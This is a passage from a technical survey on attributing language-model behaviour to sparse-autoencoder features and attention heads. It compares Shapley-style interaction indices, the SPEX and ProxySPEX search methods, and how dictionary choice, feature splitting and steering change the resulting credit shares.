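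They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, each too small to detect. The position of the edit may matter too, because they read the features at the last token, and an inserted word was always next to it, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. Scores averaged over the whole dataset also reached 0.792 for insertions, so this result doesn't depend on explaining the individual sentence well.

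GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the study covers one layer, one SAE and one task, so the figures may not carry over to larger models. A more basic limitation is that the attributions explain a probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice between two words. If the probe relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use for that choice, even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail the test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoided this mismatch by taking gradients of the model's own loss. A cleaner test of SHAP would use GPT-2's logit difference as the value function for both the attributions and the interventions.

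## Measuring interactions between features

A method that gives each feature a single number can't show how features work together. The Shapley value, for example, gives the same numbers for the AND game and the OR game. *Interaction indices* give numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. Researchers have proposed several such indices, which can give different results even for a game with three features.

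### Discrete derivatives and the Möbius transform

The interaction between features i and j can depend on which other features are present. The *discrete derivative* measures it against a background coalition T:

δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

When i and j are the only features, T is empty and the formula matches the earlier definition of an interaction. It gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 in the AND game and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR game.

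With three features, each pair has two possible backgrounds. For example, the earlier circuit with a backup needs the signal A and either the name mover B or its backup C.

| Pair | Interaction if the third feature is absent | Interaction if the third feature is present |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | 0 |
| A and C | +1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | −1 |

A and B depend on each other only when C is absent, because C can otherwise replace B. B and C are redundant only when A is present, because neither has any effect without A.

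For a group of three features, the discrete derivative is the interaction of two of them with the third present, minus their interaction with the third absent. It is −1 in this circuit, whichever pair we start from. Continuing in the same way gives the formula for a group S of any size:

δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), over all subsets L of S.

If the background is empty, this is the Harsanyi dividend Δ(S), the part of v(S) that the smaller groups inside S don't account for. The *Möbius transform* converts the values of all coalitions into dividends. For the circuit, it gives +1 to the pair A and B, +1 to the pair A and C, −1 to all three together, and 0 to every other group. The two pairs alone would add up to 2 for the intact circuit, and the three-way term corrects this to 1.

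The dividends describe a game completely, but there is one for every possible group. A readable explanation has to stop at small groups, usually pairs. The indices differ mainly in how they treat the dividends of larger groups.

### Indices that average over backgrounds

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the *Shapley interaction index* for groups of any size in 1999. It is a weighted average of discrete derivatives:

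I(S) = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! × δ_S v(T),

where the sum runs over all coalitions T that contain no member of S. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe an equivalent procedure. Fuse the members of S into one player, put the players in a random order, and measure the discrete derivative of S against whatever comes before the fused player. For a single feature, this is the Shapley value.

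The index satisfies linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom, which gives 0 to any group that contains a feature with no influence. Many indices satisfy these three axioms. The *recursive axiom* singles this one out by defining the interaction of i and j as the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent.

The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. The values of the single features already add up to v(N) − v(∅), and the values of the pairs are added to that total. In the two-feature AND game, each feature gets ½ and the pair gets 1, which makes a total of 2, although there is only 1 unit of behaviour to divide.

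The *Banzhaf interaction index* is the plain average of the discrete derivatives over all backgrounds:

I(S) = Σ δ_S v(T) / 2^(n − |S|).

For single features, the Banzhaf interaction index equals the Banzhaf value. It also satisfies the recursive axiom. When an analyst merges two features, the merged feature's interaction with a third is the sum of the interactions each had with the third before the merge. Like the Banzhaf value, the index does not satisfy efficiency.

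### Indices that divide the total

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted an index whose values for single features and groups together add up to v(N) − v(∅). Their *Shapley–Taylor index* requires the analyst to choose a maximum group size k, called the order of the explanation. Groups smaller than k get their own dividend and nothing else. Groups of exactly k features get

(k/n) Σ δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

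where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. For pairs, this is the average result of putting the features in a random order and measuring each pair's interaction against the features that precede both members.

The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function using its derivatives at a starting point, plus a remainder. The index's starting point is the empty coalition, and groups of the maximum size hold the remainder. Besides efficiency, linearity, symmetry and dummy, the index satisfies the *interaction distribution axiom*: if a group of features has an effect only when all of them are present, no smaller group gets credit for it unless that group is of the maximum size. The index does not satisfy the recursive axiom. Single features also get no credit for effects that appear only when others are present.

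Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the regression that SHAP uses, which fits an additive function to v. *Faith-Shap* adds terms for groups of up to ℓ features and keeps the same weights. It chooses the numbers E(T) to minimise

Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ E(T)]²,

where the inner sum covers the groups T inside S that have at most ℓ members. The weight μ(S) is proportional to 1 / [C(n, |S|) |S| (n − |S|)], and the fit must be exact for the empty and the full coalition. Faith-Shap is the only index of this regression type that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. It gives up the interaction distribution axiom, so the effect of a large group can change the values of single features. With equal weights on all coalitions, the same regression gives *Faith-Banzhaf*, which isn't efficient.

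*n-Shapley values* correct the Shapley interaction index so that it adds up. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define them recursively for groups of up to n features, where n now means the order of the explanation. The largest groups get their Shapley interaction index. Every smaller group S keeps its value from order n − 1, plus a correction:

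Φⁿ(S) = Φⁿ⁻¹(S) + B(n − |S|) Σ I(S ∪ K),

where the sum runs over all groups K outside S that bring the total size to n, and the B's are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins B(1) = −½. For pairs, each feature therefore gets its Shapley value minus half of its interactions. The series starts with the Shapley values at order 1 and ends with the dividends when n reaches the number of features. Like Faith-Shap, n-Shapley values give up the interaction distribution axiom, and they don't minimise Faith-Shap's error.

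### Three features that work only together

All of these indices are linear, and every game is a sum of unanimity (AND) games, so we can compare the indices completely by comparing their values on an AND game of t features. The table gives these values for explanations that include interactions only up to pairs, with t ≥ 3.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Feature, t = 3 | Pair, t = 3 | Total, t = 3 |
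|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(t − 1) | 1/2^(t − 2) | ¼ | ½ | 2¼ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2/[t(t − 1)] | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] | 6/[t(t + 1)] | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |
| n-Shapley (n = 2) | −(t − 2)/(2t) | 1/(t − 1) | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

Suppose any two of three features interact only when the third is present. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair ½, because the third feature is already present in half of the random orders. This is a sensible average of the pair's interaction, but it isn't a share of the credit, because the credit given to the single features already adds up to the total.

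Shapley–Taylor gives single features 0 because none of them has any effect alone. It divides the three-way effect equally among the three pairs.

The regression is the easiest way to understand the Faith-Shap values. By symmetry, every feature gets the same number a and every pair gets the same number b. An exact fit for the full coalition requires 3a + 3b = 1. The fitted value is therefore a for one feature and 2a + b = a + ⅓ for two, while both true values are 0. These two coalition sizes have equal weights, so the best fit minimises a² + (a + ⅓)². This gives a = −⅙ and b = ½, with fitted values of −⅙ for one feature, ⅙ for two and 1 for three. Using the Shapley–Taylor values in the same way gives 0, ⅓ and 1, with twice the squared error.

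The value of −⅙ for a feature offsets the positive values of the pairs, which would otherwise predict too high a v for two features. It doesn't mean that the feature suppresses the behaviour, since adding a feature never lowers v in this game. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree here but differ for larger groups. When ten features have an effect only if all are present, each feature gets about −0.15 from Faith-Shap and −0.4 from n-Shapley values.

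The standard axioms don't determine a single index. If three features work only together, and an index assigns a to each feature alone and b to each pair, symmetry and efficiency require 3a + 3b = 1. Linearity and dummy add no further constraint, so a can take any value. When the explanation contains only single features, there is no b and a must be ⅓, which is why the Shapley value is unique. If we split each pair's value equally between its members, all three efficient indices again give each feature a total of ⅓. They differ only in how much of that total they assign to features alone and how much to pairs.

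For the circuit with a backup, the choice of index matters less. Shapley–Taylor gives the name mover and its backup an interaction of −⅓, and the other indices in the table give −½. All of these values are negative, which indicates the redundancy that the Shapley shares don't show.

### The dispute between Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

Dhamdhere and colleagues want to separate the effects of groups of different sizes, so that a group's effect isn't attributed to one of its members. They admit that the effects assigned to the largest groups in an explanation still include those of even larger groups. Raising the order (the maximum group size) reduces this problem but makes the explanation longer.

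"The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index", which predates Faith-Shap, argues against the Shapley interaction index. In one of its examples, each of three features adds 1 to the output, and all three together add a further c. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the interactions add up to 1.5c. Subtracting half of each feature's interactions from its Shapley value restores the total, but leaves each feature with 1 − c/6 (the paper has 1 − c/3, an arithmetic slip). If c is greater than 6, a feature that adds 1 by itself therefore gets a negative value. This corrected version is the n-Shapley value for pairs. Faith-Shap gives the same numbers here, so the objection applies to it too.

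Another example is a majority vote among three features, where v = 1 if at least two are present. Shapley–Taylor gives 0 to each feature and ⅓ to each pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find reasonable because no feature alone can make v = 1. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, because the interaction between two features is +1 if the third is absent and −1 if it is present, and these cancel. Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0 but assigns ⅓ to each feature, so it represents the vote as purely additive.

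Tsai and colleagues reply that the interaction distribution axiom is less natural than the others and favours the largest groups too much. Under this axiom, a single feature's value depends only on what it does with nothing else present. They illustrate this with 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses p units because its members may not cooperate. One would expect values close to 1 for each person and −p for each pair.

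| Index | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 because nobody can do the task alone. To satisfy efficiency, the values for pairs must then add up to the whole output, so they are positive for p = 0.1, although working in pairs reduces the output. For p = 0.2, the losses exactly cancel the contributions of all 11 people, so every value is 0, even though smaller teams produce something.

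These results depend on how each index weights backgrounds. Shapley–Taylor's pair values give the most weight to backgrounds with few features present, Faith-Shap to those with about half, and the Shapley interaction index weights all sizes equally. Each side's examples therefore suit its own index. The task example has an exception for very small teams, which distorts Shapley–Taylor, while the majority vote depends on a change near the halfway point that Faith-Shap averages out.

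For features inside a model, the single-feature values of Shapley–Taylor are the denoising effects, v({i}) − v(∅). This index suits someone who wants to know what each feature restores from a fully corrupted state, and what pairs add. An equivalent expansion from the intact model would use noising effects instead. Faith-Shap is better for predicting what happens when many different combinations of features are missing, because it minimises the error in these predictions.

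Faith-Shap may also take fewer evaluations of v to estimate. Tsai and colleagues counted how many each index needed to reach a set accuracy for pairs. On film reviews with 15 words, the average was 887 for Faith-Shap, 2,781 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. However, they estimated Faith-Shap by a regression that favours sparse solutions and the other two by sampling random orders, so part of the difference may come from the estimation method.

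Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree if no interaction involves more features than the explanation allows. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three then recover the model's actual terms, so a difference between any two is a sign of larger interactions. Enouen and Liu extend their result on Shapley values to Faith-Shap. They show that Faith-Shap with groups of up to k features can answer every question about a class of models only if those models have no interactions among more than k features.

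None of the indices can correct for the choice of baseline. In the earlier example, where a model reads x₁ and ignores its exact copy x₂, the interaction is 0 under independent replacement and −½ under conditional replacement. The −½ comes from redundancy in the data, since the model never uses x₂.

### Searching for interactions with SPEX

Most software for these indices estimates a value for every group up to the chosen size, which limits it to about 20 features. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the groups by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few features. The paper applies the method to a model's inputs, such as the words of a review, and masks the words outside each coalition.

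SPEX uses a *Fourier transform* of the value function. For each group T, it defines a coefficient

F(T) = average over all coalitions S of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) v(S),

which compares coalitions that contain an even number of T's members with those that contain an odd number. Multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index of T, and similar formulas convert the full set of coefficients into the other indices. Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients to dividends because they are less sensitive to noise. The dividend of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 measurements, so their errors accumulate, whereas the errors in a Fourier coefficient tend to average out.

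The search for large coefficients has three steps:

1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs produces 256 sums, and each group's coefficient goes into exactly one of them. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one that matters.
2. Find out which group that coefficient belongs to. To do this, run the 256 masks again with a chosen set of inputs switched, so that masked inputs become visible and visible ones become masked. A sum changes sign if its dominant group contains an odd number of the switched inputs. Each repetition therefore reveals one bit of information about the group.
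3. Repeat the process with two more sets of random masks. When a coefficient has been identified in one set, subtract it from the sums in the others, which may leave another large coefficient on its own.

The switched sets in step 2 come from an error-correcting code of a kind that engineers use to send messages over noisy channels. The basic decoder can identify a group if the number of its members plus the number of wrong bits is at most five. This takes about 5 log₂ n repetitions, for a total of roughly

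3 × 256 × 5 log₂ n

runs of the model. That is about 25,000 runs for 100 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000, so ten times as many inputs require only half as many runs again.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the coefficients predicted a model's output on 10,000 new random masks per example. The tasks were judging film reviews and answering questions about texts. On short inputs, SPEX did about as well as the best existing interaction indices. On long inputs, where those indices were too slow to run, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score each input separately. In one example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

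They also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

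In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) edited the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the error rate to nearly zero. This fits the idea that the model recognised the familiar puzzle from a combination of words. Replacing all four words is also a larger edit, so a control that replaced four other words would strengthen the evidence.

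### A cheaper search with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming that important interactions are *hierarchical*: if a group of features has a large Fourier coefficient, the groups formed by removing one member usually do too. They checked this by running SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until it predicted the outputs well. On average, more than 80% of these smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

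Hierarchy in this sense can hold even when the smaller groups have no effects of their own. In the AND game with three features, only the full group has any effect, yet the Fourier coefficients of all eight groups, including the empty one, have the same size of ⅛.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains a faster substitute to predict the outputs. The substitute is a set of *gradient-boosted trees*, small decision trees trained in sequence so that each corrects the remaining errors. A tree splits the masks by whether one input is present, then splits each half by another input, and so on. Training chooses one split at a time, so it finds a group of inputs most easily when some of them affect the output without the rest. An exact formula converts the finished trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 coefficients are usually enough.

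Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for n inputs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs. Across four datasets, with up to 512 inputs per example, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% more accurately than an additive model. On film reviews and captioned images, SPEX needed about ten times as many runs as ProxySPEX to reach the same accuracy. The trees did poorly on artificial functions built from groups of five features without any of their subgroups, because those functions violate the hierarchy assumption.

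### Pruning attention heads

Both algorithms need only the value of v for chosen coalitions, so they work for internal components as well as inputs. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three groups of three neighbouring layers, near the start, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads in each group. For each of 5,000 random coalitions, they set the outputs of heads outside the coalition to zero, scaled up the rest to compensate, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. This took about two and a half hours on one processor.

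They then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on 111 other questions. These models were more accurate than ones pruned with an additive fit and than the best of 5,000 random choices of the same size. Some did better on the history questions than the intact model. The fitted interactions, most of them between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers.

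The pruning results are good evidence that interactions help predict which heads the model can lose, but weaker evidence about how the intact model works. A random coalition contains each head with probability one half, so about 95% of the coalitions kept between 38 and 58 of the 96 heads. The coefficients therefore mostly describe a model missing about half of the heads in those layers, and two heads that interact in that reduced model may not interact when all the others are present.

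## How the choice of features changes the shares

A model's architecture determines its attention heads, so studies that divide credit among a model's heads all use the same ones. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), however, depend on how it was trained. Two SAEs can describe the same activation with different features, so Shapley values calculated over those features can divide credit for the same computation differently.

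### Cutting one feature in two

Suppose a behaviour needs both feature A and feature B, so each has a Shapley value of ½. A second dictionary has the same B but replaces A with two features, each with half of A's vector. The activation and everything the model does with it stay the same, but the shares now depend on how later layers respond when only half of A's vector is present.

If half of A is enough, the behaviour appears when B is present with at least one of A's halves, as in the earlier circuit with a backup, so B gets ⅔ and each half gets ⅙. If the behaviour needs all of A, the three features form an AND game and get ⅓ each, so A's halves get ⅔ together. If half of A produces half of the behaviour, B still gets ½ and A's halves still get ½ together.

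| What half of A produces when B is present | B | Each half of A | A in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A not split) | ½ | | ½ |
| The full behaviour | ⅔ | ⅙ | ⅓ |
| Nothing | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Half of the behaviour | ½ | ¼ | ½ |

Cutting A into more pieces changes B's share more. If the n pieces are interchangeable, B gets n/(n + 1), because it fails to cause the behaviour only when it is added before all of them. If all n pieces are necessary, B gets 1/(n + 1). Cutting A into nine pieces can therefore raise B's share to 90% or lower it to 10%. It also spreads A's credit over more features, which affects any score of how concentrated the credit is.

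The Banzhaf value keeps A's total at ½ in every row of the table, but B's value changes to ¾ if the halves are interchangeable and to ¼ if both are necessary. Integrated gradients keeps both totals the same if v has a slope, the baselines are 0 and the pieces add up to A's original vector. This is because the straight path from the baseline to the activation is then the same for both dictionaries, and at every point on it the slope along A's vector is the sum of the slopes along the pieces.

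### Grouping features first

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, restores the original shares if an analyst puts the two halves of A in one group. The grouping allows only the four orders that keep the halves together. B comes last in two of these and causes the behaviour, while in the other two it comes first and one of the halves causes the behaviour. B therefore gets ½ and each half gets ¼, whether the halves are interchangeable or both necessary. In general, a group's total is the Shapley value it would have as a single player.

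The shares depend on how an analyst chooses to group the features. In the circuit with a backup, the signal about the repeated name gets ⅔ without any grouping. If the analyst groups the name mover with its backup, the signal gets ½ and the other two get ¼ each. The analyst might instead group the signal with the name mover, because they are successive steps in one mechanism. The signal then gets ¾, the name mover gets ¼, and the backup gets nothing.

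Similarity, which seems an obvious basis for grouping features, can be measured in several ways. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare features by their directions, when they fire, and their effects on the output. They prove that two features can have the same direction but never fire on the same input, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects if later layers map them to the same change in the output.

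### Feature splitting and absorption

Trained dictionaries divide up concepts in two well-known ways. One is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. Suvorikova and colleagues model an ideal case in which the new features share the old one's direction but each fires on a different part of the inputs, so only one is active on any prompt. If the baseline is 0, the inactive features already equal their baselines and get no credit, so the active one gets the old feature's whole share. This kind of splitting does not change B's share, but averaging over many prompts divides the old feature's credit among the new ones, and each may look unimportant.

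With mean ablation, by contrast, a feature that is inactive on the prompt can get credit. Its average activation is above 0, so replacing its value with that average adds some of the feature's direction to the model's activation vector.

*Absorption* happens when a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for whatever else the word "short" represents. A dictionary with separate features for p and q needs both to be active on this word. A dictionary whose "short" feature has the direction p + q reconstructs the activation equally well with that feature alone. Training penalises feature activity, so it favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short".

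Absorption changes which feature gets the credit. Suppose the "starts with S" feature has direction p and the "short" feature has direction q. If the model uses only p to name the first letter of "short", "starts with S" gets all the credit. After absorption, the "short" feature has direction p + q and gets all the credit instead. A researcher who averages over many words will underestimate the general feature, because some of its effect is now credited to features for particular words. If a behaviour needs both p and q, the separate features get ½ each, as in an AND game. The absorbed feature gets all the credit, so the interaction is no longer visible. Grouping the general and specific features gives the same total under both dictionaries, but it doesn't recover the division between them.

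*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a standard absorption score, the fraction of a concept's cases that its main feature misses but other features cover. If the "starts with S" feature misses three of ten words that start with S and other features cover those three, the score is 30%. The score tends to be high for SAEs that allow few active features at a time.

The strength of the sparsity penalty can even determine whether specific concepts get features at all. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply the word "absorption" to a different merger, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared direction for fruit. Their model has k specific concepts active at once, each differing from the shared direction by an amount α, and a penalty λ for every active feature. The shared direction is cheaper than separate features when

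λ > α²k/(k − 1).

Separate features add kλ to the loss, while a shared direction adds λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², so the shared direction is favoured when kλ exceeds λ + kα². Zhang and colleagues tested this formula on synthetic data, and it predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 cases. This suggests that if two researchers choose different values for the penalty λ, one could divide credit between "apple" and "banana" while the other gives it all to "fruit".

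### Do separately trained dictionaries agree?

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as *identifiable* if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to find approximately the same features, apart from their order and sign. In practice, training runs find different sets of features even when only the random starting weights differ.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of an SAE's features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable fraction, which levelled off at about 8%.

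The unstable features matter less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the model's predictions much less. Large shares of credit are therefore more likely to belong to features that another training run would also find. Behaviours that depend on spelling may be an exception, since automatic descriptions of the unstable features often mentioned letter patterns and word fragments.

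Many unstable features also seem to be different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Together they cover a similar region from run to run, but each run divides it along different directions. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a learned feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe it, so credit for the whole region should be more reproducible than credit for a single feature in it.

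Partial matches are common too. Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries by matching their features' *energy*, or average squared activation, assigning as much of it as possible to features that fire in the same places. In a very small model of children's stories, two dictionaries each had a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad". The matching assigned 98.75% of the first feature's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's energy. The first feature therefore resembles part of the second. Suvorikova and colleagues note that such a match doesn't show that two features have the same meaning or effect on the output.

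These comparisons all hold the size of the dictionary fixed. Evidence about dictionaries of different sizes is more limited but consistent with them. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and others, which found that features vary with dictionary size and that SAE features are not canonical units. Gerasimov and colleagues again found a large stable group of features and a smaller unstable one at each size they tried. In *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studied models that outline structures in medical images, small dictionaries had broad, less interpretable features, while large ones split features further and had many more that never fired.

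Real models don't come with a list of correct features, so *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) used synthetic data with 256 known features. None of its 200 training runs recovered them all, and only 44 recovered even one closely. Splitting occurred in 5 of 20 runs with the 512-feature dictionary. Most learned features aligned only loosely with the true directions, without cleanly matching or splitting them. SAEs recovered features much better in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, so the result depends heavily on the data and training settings. A more direct test for credit would compute shares for one behaviour with two dictionaries and check whether matching features, or groups of them, get the same amount.

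### How nearly the effects of SAE features add up

Even if no dictionary is uniquely correct, some may be easier to use. If the separate effects of a dictionary's features predict their joint effect, different ways of dividing the credit give similar answers. Ma and colleagues measured this in 18 settings, combining three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) with six behaviours: copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, IOI and comparing numbers.

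The players were again each prompt's 16 most active features. Ma and colleagues used 256 of the sampled coalitions to fit an additive function and the other 128 to test it. The *additivity residual* is the fraction of the variation in behaviour that the best additive function can't explain:

SAR₁ = average of [v(S) − a(S)]² / variance of v(S).

Here a(S) is a constant plus one number for each feature in S, and the average and variance are over all coalitions. SAR₂ is the residual when a(S) also includes a number for each pair of features in S.

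SAR₁ is 0 for an additive game. For the AND game with two features, the best additive function misses every coalition's value by ¼, so SAR₁ is (1/16)/(3/16) = ⅓. The OR game has the same SAR₁, because SAR₁ measures the amount of interaction but not its sign. SAR₁ also depends on the dictionary. Splitting A into two features in the AND game lowers SAR₁ to about 0.27 if the halves are interchangeable and raises it to about 0.57 if both are necessary.

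Ma and colleagues prove that SAR₁ is exactly the fraction of the variation due to interactions, as long as each feature is in or out of a coalition independently of the others. SAR₁ also limits how badly the additive function can rank coalitions. If random pairs of coalitions are weighted by the squared difference in their behaviour, the pairs that the function puts in the wrong order make up at most a fraction SAR₁ of the total weight.

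In the median prompt, individual effects left only 1.5% (IOI in Mistral-7B) to 8.2% (pronouns in Llama-3.1 8B) of the variation unexplained. The main measurements came from late layers, where little computation remains that could make the features interact. This residual was usually larger at earlier layers. For IOI in Mistral-7B, it was 12.7% at layer 8 and 1.5% at layer 24. For name copying in Llama-3.1 8B, however, it rose from 20% at layer 8 to 26% at layer 27.

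A small residual doesn't rule out backups outside the selected features. Suppose a behaviour needs B and either of two copies of A, but only one copy is among the 16 features. The other copy is then present in every coalition, so B gets all the credit, the selected copy gets none, and the game looks perfectly additive. The residual also mostly reflects how the model behaves without about half of the features under study, as with the random coalitions of attention heads in the ProxySPEX experiment, so it is little evidence of what happens when just one is removed.

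*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) seems to show the opposite in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating three related SAE features together had only 59% of the effect expected from adding up their separate effects. But the two results aren't comparable, because Kendiukhov added up the absolute sizes of the effects, which makes features that push in opposite directions look redundant. For example, effects of +3 and −2 that add exactly give a combined effect of +1, which is only 20% of the 5 expected from their absolute sizes. The study also tested only eight groups of three and measured changes in later features, not in the model's output.

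### SAE features compared with random rotations

To test whether the small residuals have anything to do with the SAE, Ma and colleagues replaced its 16 features with random mixtures of them. Each replacement is a *rotation*, meaning that the new vectors span the same 16-dimensional space and have the same sum as the old ones. The full and empty coalitions therefore produce the same activations as before, and only the division into individual features changes. They used 100 prompts per setting and eight rotations per prompt.

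The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 settings. The gap was large in some settings, such as pronouns in Mistral-7B (2.4% against 14.1%), but two were nearly tied. The medians were 2.1% and 2.4% for IOI in Gemma-3 4B, and 6.5% and 6.6% for number comparison in Mistral-7B, where the SAE did better on only 54% of prompts.

Part of the SAE's advantage may arise because a rotation splits features. If a behaviour depends on a single feature that is either present or absent, the game is additive however nonlinear the model is. A rotation spreads that feature over several vectors, so coalitions contain different amounts of it, and any curvature in the model's response counts as interaction. Cutting A in half has the same effect. The SAE would therefore do better than a rotation if it had found directions that the model uses separately, but also if one feature had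 a much larger effect than the rest. Random mixtures are also a weak baseline, and comparing two trained dictionaries would be a harder test.

Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. They measured how often an additive function wrongly predicted whether a coalition of features would strengthen or weaken the behaviour. The additivity residual correlated with this error rate at 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the behaviour, while the correlation for the SAE's reconstruction error was close to zero or slightly negative. An SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately therefore does not necessarily have features whose effects add up.

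### What pairs add, and why steering is harder

Adding a number for each pair of features improved the predictions in all 18 settings. Ma and colleagues measured *rank fidelity*, the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour on coalitions they hadn't used for fitting. Its average rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The pairwise function was also better for choosing coalitions. Its top-ranked coalition fell short of the best one tested by 0.5% of the behaviour's full range, compared with 2.7% for the additive function.

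With 16 features, there are 120 pairs, and adding 120 numbers could improve a fit even if the pairs didn't interact. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the pairs with 120 randomly chosen groups of three. Pairs gave better rankings than the groups of three in every setting, so the improvement comes from real pairwise interactions. The improvement is small because the additive function was already very accurate.

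The additive function did much worse when Ma and colleagues combined steering directions. They took 16 SAE features, each from a different layer between 12 and 30, that earlier work had selected for improving Llama-3.1 8B's answers to exam questions. For each of 1,024 combinations, they added the chosen directions while the model ran and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions.

| | Active features, average of 18 settings | Combined steering directions |
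|---|---|---|
| Rank fidelity, individual effects only | 0.978 | 0.587 |
| Rank fidelity with pairs | 0.996 | 0.779 |

Individual steering effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairwise effects reduced this to 39%. So someone who tests steering directions one at a time can't safely predict what several will do together. Within single subjects, adding pairwise effects lowered rank fidelity in 4 of the 14, most of all in law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, so its accuracy could change only in steps of one percentage point, and the pairwise function has many parameters to fit.

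Steering may not be the only reason for the difference. The active features all came from one layer, whereas a steering direction at layer 12 changes the activations that reach the directions added later. The behaviours in the first experiment were logits or differences between logits, which change smoothly, but accuracy changes only when a different answer gets the highest logit. Two small changes to the logits can therefore have no effect on accuracy separately but change the answer together. The size of an intervention also matters. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each active feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of the nine settings they tested.

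The number of features also affects the residual. In an additional test with fewer coalitions, the steering residual was 26% for 6 directions and 78% for 16. In Gemma-3 1B, increasing the active features from 6 to 20 raised the residual for number comparison from 4.6% to 8.7%. A longer list of features can thus make an explanation more complete while making the individual effects less informative.

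### Using pairs to choose which features to keep

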